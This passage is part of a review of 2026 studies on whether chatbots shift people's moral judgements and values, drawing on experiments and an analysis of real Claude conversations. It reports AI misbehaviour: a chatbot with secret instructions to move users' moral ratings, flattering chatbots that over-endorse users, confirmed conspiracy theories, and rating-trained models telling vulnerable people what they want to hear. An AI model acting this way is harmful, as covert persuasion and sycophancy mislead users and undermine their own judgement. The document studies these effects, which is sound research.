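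Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to follow one rule or the other. They showed some participants the relevant calculations, trained others to apply the rule, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. The first two methods brought people's choices close to the intended rule. The new wording had a significant effect only for some rules and settings. In a follow-up experiment, participants had to apply the rule they had learned to a new task. For one of the rules, their choices did not conform to it, perhaps because the exercise was too tiring.

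The rewards in the game stayed the same, and the researchers did not try to change what participants wanted. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they changed the planner but not the reward function. This may give engineers better data to learn from. It also means that engineers cannot conclude from a change in a user's choices that the user's values have changed, because a different question or a short lesson can also change those choices.

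### Moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured moral judgments, which are closer to values. In the study, 53 participants in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For four other acts, a second chatbot kept the conversation away from morality.

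The table gives the average ratings for the 26 participants whom the chatbot pushed in both directions and who returned for the follow-up.

| Aim of the chatbot | Before | Just after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more lenient judgement | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| A stricter judgement | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| No moral discussion | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The changes lasted at least two weeks. Teng and colleagues say the changes also grew stronger over that time, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the acts.

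The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people repeat them, even without persuasion, so this tendency could account for some of the chatbot's apparent effect. The control average would not reveal it if high and low ratings moved in opposite directions. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Choosing at random, for every act, whether the chatbot argued for a higher or lower rating would have been a stronger safeguard.

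Despite the paper's title, participants judged particular acts rather than reporting their general values. Someone might become more lenient towards the manager after hearing that a small business needs people it can trust, and still value fairness as much as before. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can change moral judgements for two weeks, but weaker evidence that it can change the values behind them.

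### A questionnaire about values

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values themselves with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which people read short descriptions of a person and rate from 1 to 6 how similar they are to that person. The questionnaire covers 19 values in four groups. Two of the groups, openness to change and self-enhancement, concern a person's own interests. The other two, conservation (which includes security and tradition) and self-transcendence (which includes care for others), concern relations with other people.

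In the experiment, 200 adults in the United States completed three rounds. In each round, they read about a real person's dilemma, wrote advice, and completed a different third of the questionnaire. One person had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. In the second round, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The chatbots were instructed to help participants think without recommending anything or arguing for any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations.

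Someone who rates every description 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every description 3. The researchers therefore subtracted each person's average rating from their scores. They then compared the personal values with the social ones:

$$\frac{4\,\text{OC}+3\,\text{SE}}{7}-\frac{5\,\text{CO}+5\,\text{ST}}{10}$$

The letters stand for openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence, and each weight is the number of questions about that group. A higher result means the person gives more priority to their own interests.

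After the conversations, this score had risen more than in the control group by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, or about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Self-enhancement accounted for most of the increase, and participants did not report caring much less about others. In the third round, with a new dilemma and no AI, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant, so the shift had faded within a session that typically lasted about half an hour.

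Because the researchers assigned participants at random, the experiment is good evidence that a conversation can change how people answer questions about their values, even if the AI isn't trying to persuade them. It is not evidence of lasting value drift. Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values that are active while someone makes a judgement from the person's broader priorities, which usually change over years. They compare the effect to a magnet briefly deflecting a compass. A brief shift can still matter if someone like Omar makes a lasting decision during it.

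The experiment does not show what caused the shift. Participants who talked to a chatbot spent nearly four minutes longer on that round than those who read the text, so the extra time to think may have mattered. The chatbot could also raise new considerations, which the fixed text did not. The researchers suggest that participants may have shifted in the same direction because of the individualistic values that earlier research found in commercial language models. But all three dilemmas set personal interests against social ones, which may have made those values especially prominent.

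Participants moved towards personal interests on average, but their value priorities did not noticeably converge. A study that measured only loss of diversity would therefore have missed the shift.

A brief intervention can have a longer-lasting effect on the values people report in a questionnaire. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier 30-minute exercise whose effects were still detectable four weeks later, though it deliberately targeted particular values and did not involve a chatbot. Researchers who find an immediate effect therefore need to follow participants for weeks before deciding whether it lasts.

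### Why persuasion under instruction does not establish drift

Experiments that instruct an AI to persuade show how well it can change people's minds when someone wants it to. This matters for propaganda and advertising, but in ordinary use an assistant usually has no such instruction. It might argue for a policy with one user and against it with another, or help someone with a spreadsheet without mentioning politics. Even if it influenced attitudes in every conversation, the effects might cancel out or fade before the next one.

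*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested models without instructing them to persuade. In the study, 4,088 participants in the United States each talked to one of six widely used models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed a set of policy proposals and the rest discussed travel. The policy conversations changed participants' policy attitudes significantly compared with the travel conversations, but modestly compared with earlier experiments in which researchers instructed AI to persuade. About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

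Individual attitudes changed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for questions about US politics, and 1.30 points for questions about AI policy. These averages count movement in either direction, including the random differences that appear whenever people answer a question twice, so they are not comparable with the 13-point shift toward the AI's argued position that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

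To judge whether the influence was acceptable, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced information, discusses an issue and questions experts. The chatbots tended to move average attitudes in the same direction as the polls had, while the travel conversations did not. The researchers take this as a sign that the influence was broadly beneficial, but warn that a chatbot may reach the same result by a different route. Similarly, it is hard to tell a good teacher from a cult by looking only at what their pupils end up valuing. Unlike the polls, the chatbots did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

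This design is closer to ordinary use, but the researchers still chose the topics and paid people to discuss them. They measured attitudes right after one conversation, so the experiment cannot show whether the changes lasted or whether repeated use would add to them.

An AI can also influence someone by agreeing with them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50 per cent more than other people did when judging the same situation. The flattery may have made users more certain they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. The research measured users' beliefs about their own conduct and their intentions, not their values. A standard persuasion experiment could miss this effect, because the user's opinion stays the same and only becomes harder to change.

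### Whether people notice the influence

Users often seem unable to report when an AI has changed them, which makes drift harder to study. Teng and colleagues found that participants rated the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one as about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, because the ratings do not show whether participants suspected an attempt to persuade them. Rahman and colleagues found that participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict whose values shifted. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with participants' sense that their partner had lied (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

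Evidence is mixed on whether warning users about an AI's bias reduces its influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct the beliefs of 2,144 people in the United States who disagreed with most economists about a policy question. It persuaded people across political groups, but less so when they had reason to think it was politically biased. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which warnings did not reduce the influence of biased writing assistants. People may find it easier to resist a chatbot that openly argues with them than one that suggests the next words of their essay.

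### What records of real conversations show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers were from the University of Toronto and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used language models to rate each conversation for three kinds of risk. *Reality distortion* concerns false beliefs, *value judgement distortion* concerns judgements that are not true to the user's own values, and *action distortion* concerns actions that conflict with those values.

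A user's own values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for distortion. For value judgements, they looked at how far users handed moral decisions to Claude. A severe case would be a user who says they trust only Claude's ethical guidance. In typical conversations of this kind, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave confident verdicts, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users appeared to accept them, with few objecting.

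For each kind of distortion, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

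The researchers also looked for signs that users' beliefs, value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. They found evidence of false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, for example when users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. They found evidence of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, for example when users sent messages Claude had drafted and then wrote that the words weren't their own. They found no cases of distorted value judgements, but their method could detect one only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed probably wouldn't see a problem.

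Even a confirmed case might not be value drift. A user who accepts that her partner is "toxic" may have changed her judgement of him but still value the same things in a relationship. Conversely, a user might come to value honesty more through a conversation in which Claude only asked questions, and the researchers would rate that conversation as harmless. They measure whether people hand over their judgement, which may make drift more likely, but they do not measure drift itself.

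In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. This fits the experiments with simulated users, in which training on ratings taught a model to tell vulnerable people what they wanted to hear. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but different kinds of users may have begun to submit ratings.

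Records like these can show how often a pattern occurs among real users, which an experiment with invented tasks cannot. But they cannot show that Claude caused the pattern, because people who already doubt their own judgement may be the most likely to ask Claude for a verdict. And since the researchers examined conversations one at a time, they could not tell whether any person's values changed over time.

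### Measuring drift in ordinary use

Researchers could test whether ordinary use changes values by randomly assigning some people to use an assistant for a year and others to do without one. Both groups would complete a values questionnaire before, during and after that year, and again after a break. None of the studies above used this design, in which random assignment would show whether the assistant caused any difference and the final questionnaire would show whether that difference lasted.

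Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that each conversation moves a person's score by 0.4 points, as in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, and that 1 per cent of that shift, or 0.004 points, remains. After 100 conversations in the same direction, these remainders would add up to a lasting shift of 0.4 points. With 50 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect a difference between two chatbots only if it was at least about 0.37 points, so the remainder from one conversation would have been far too small to detect.
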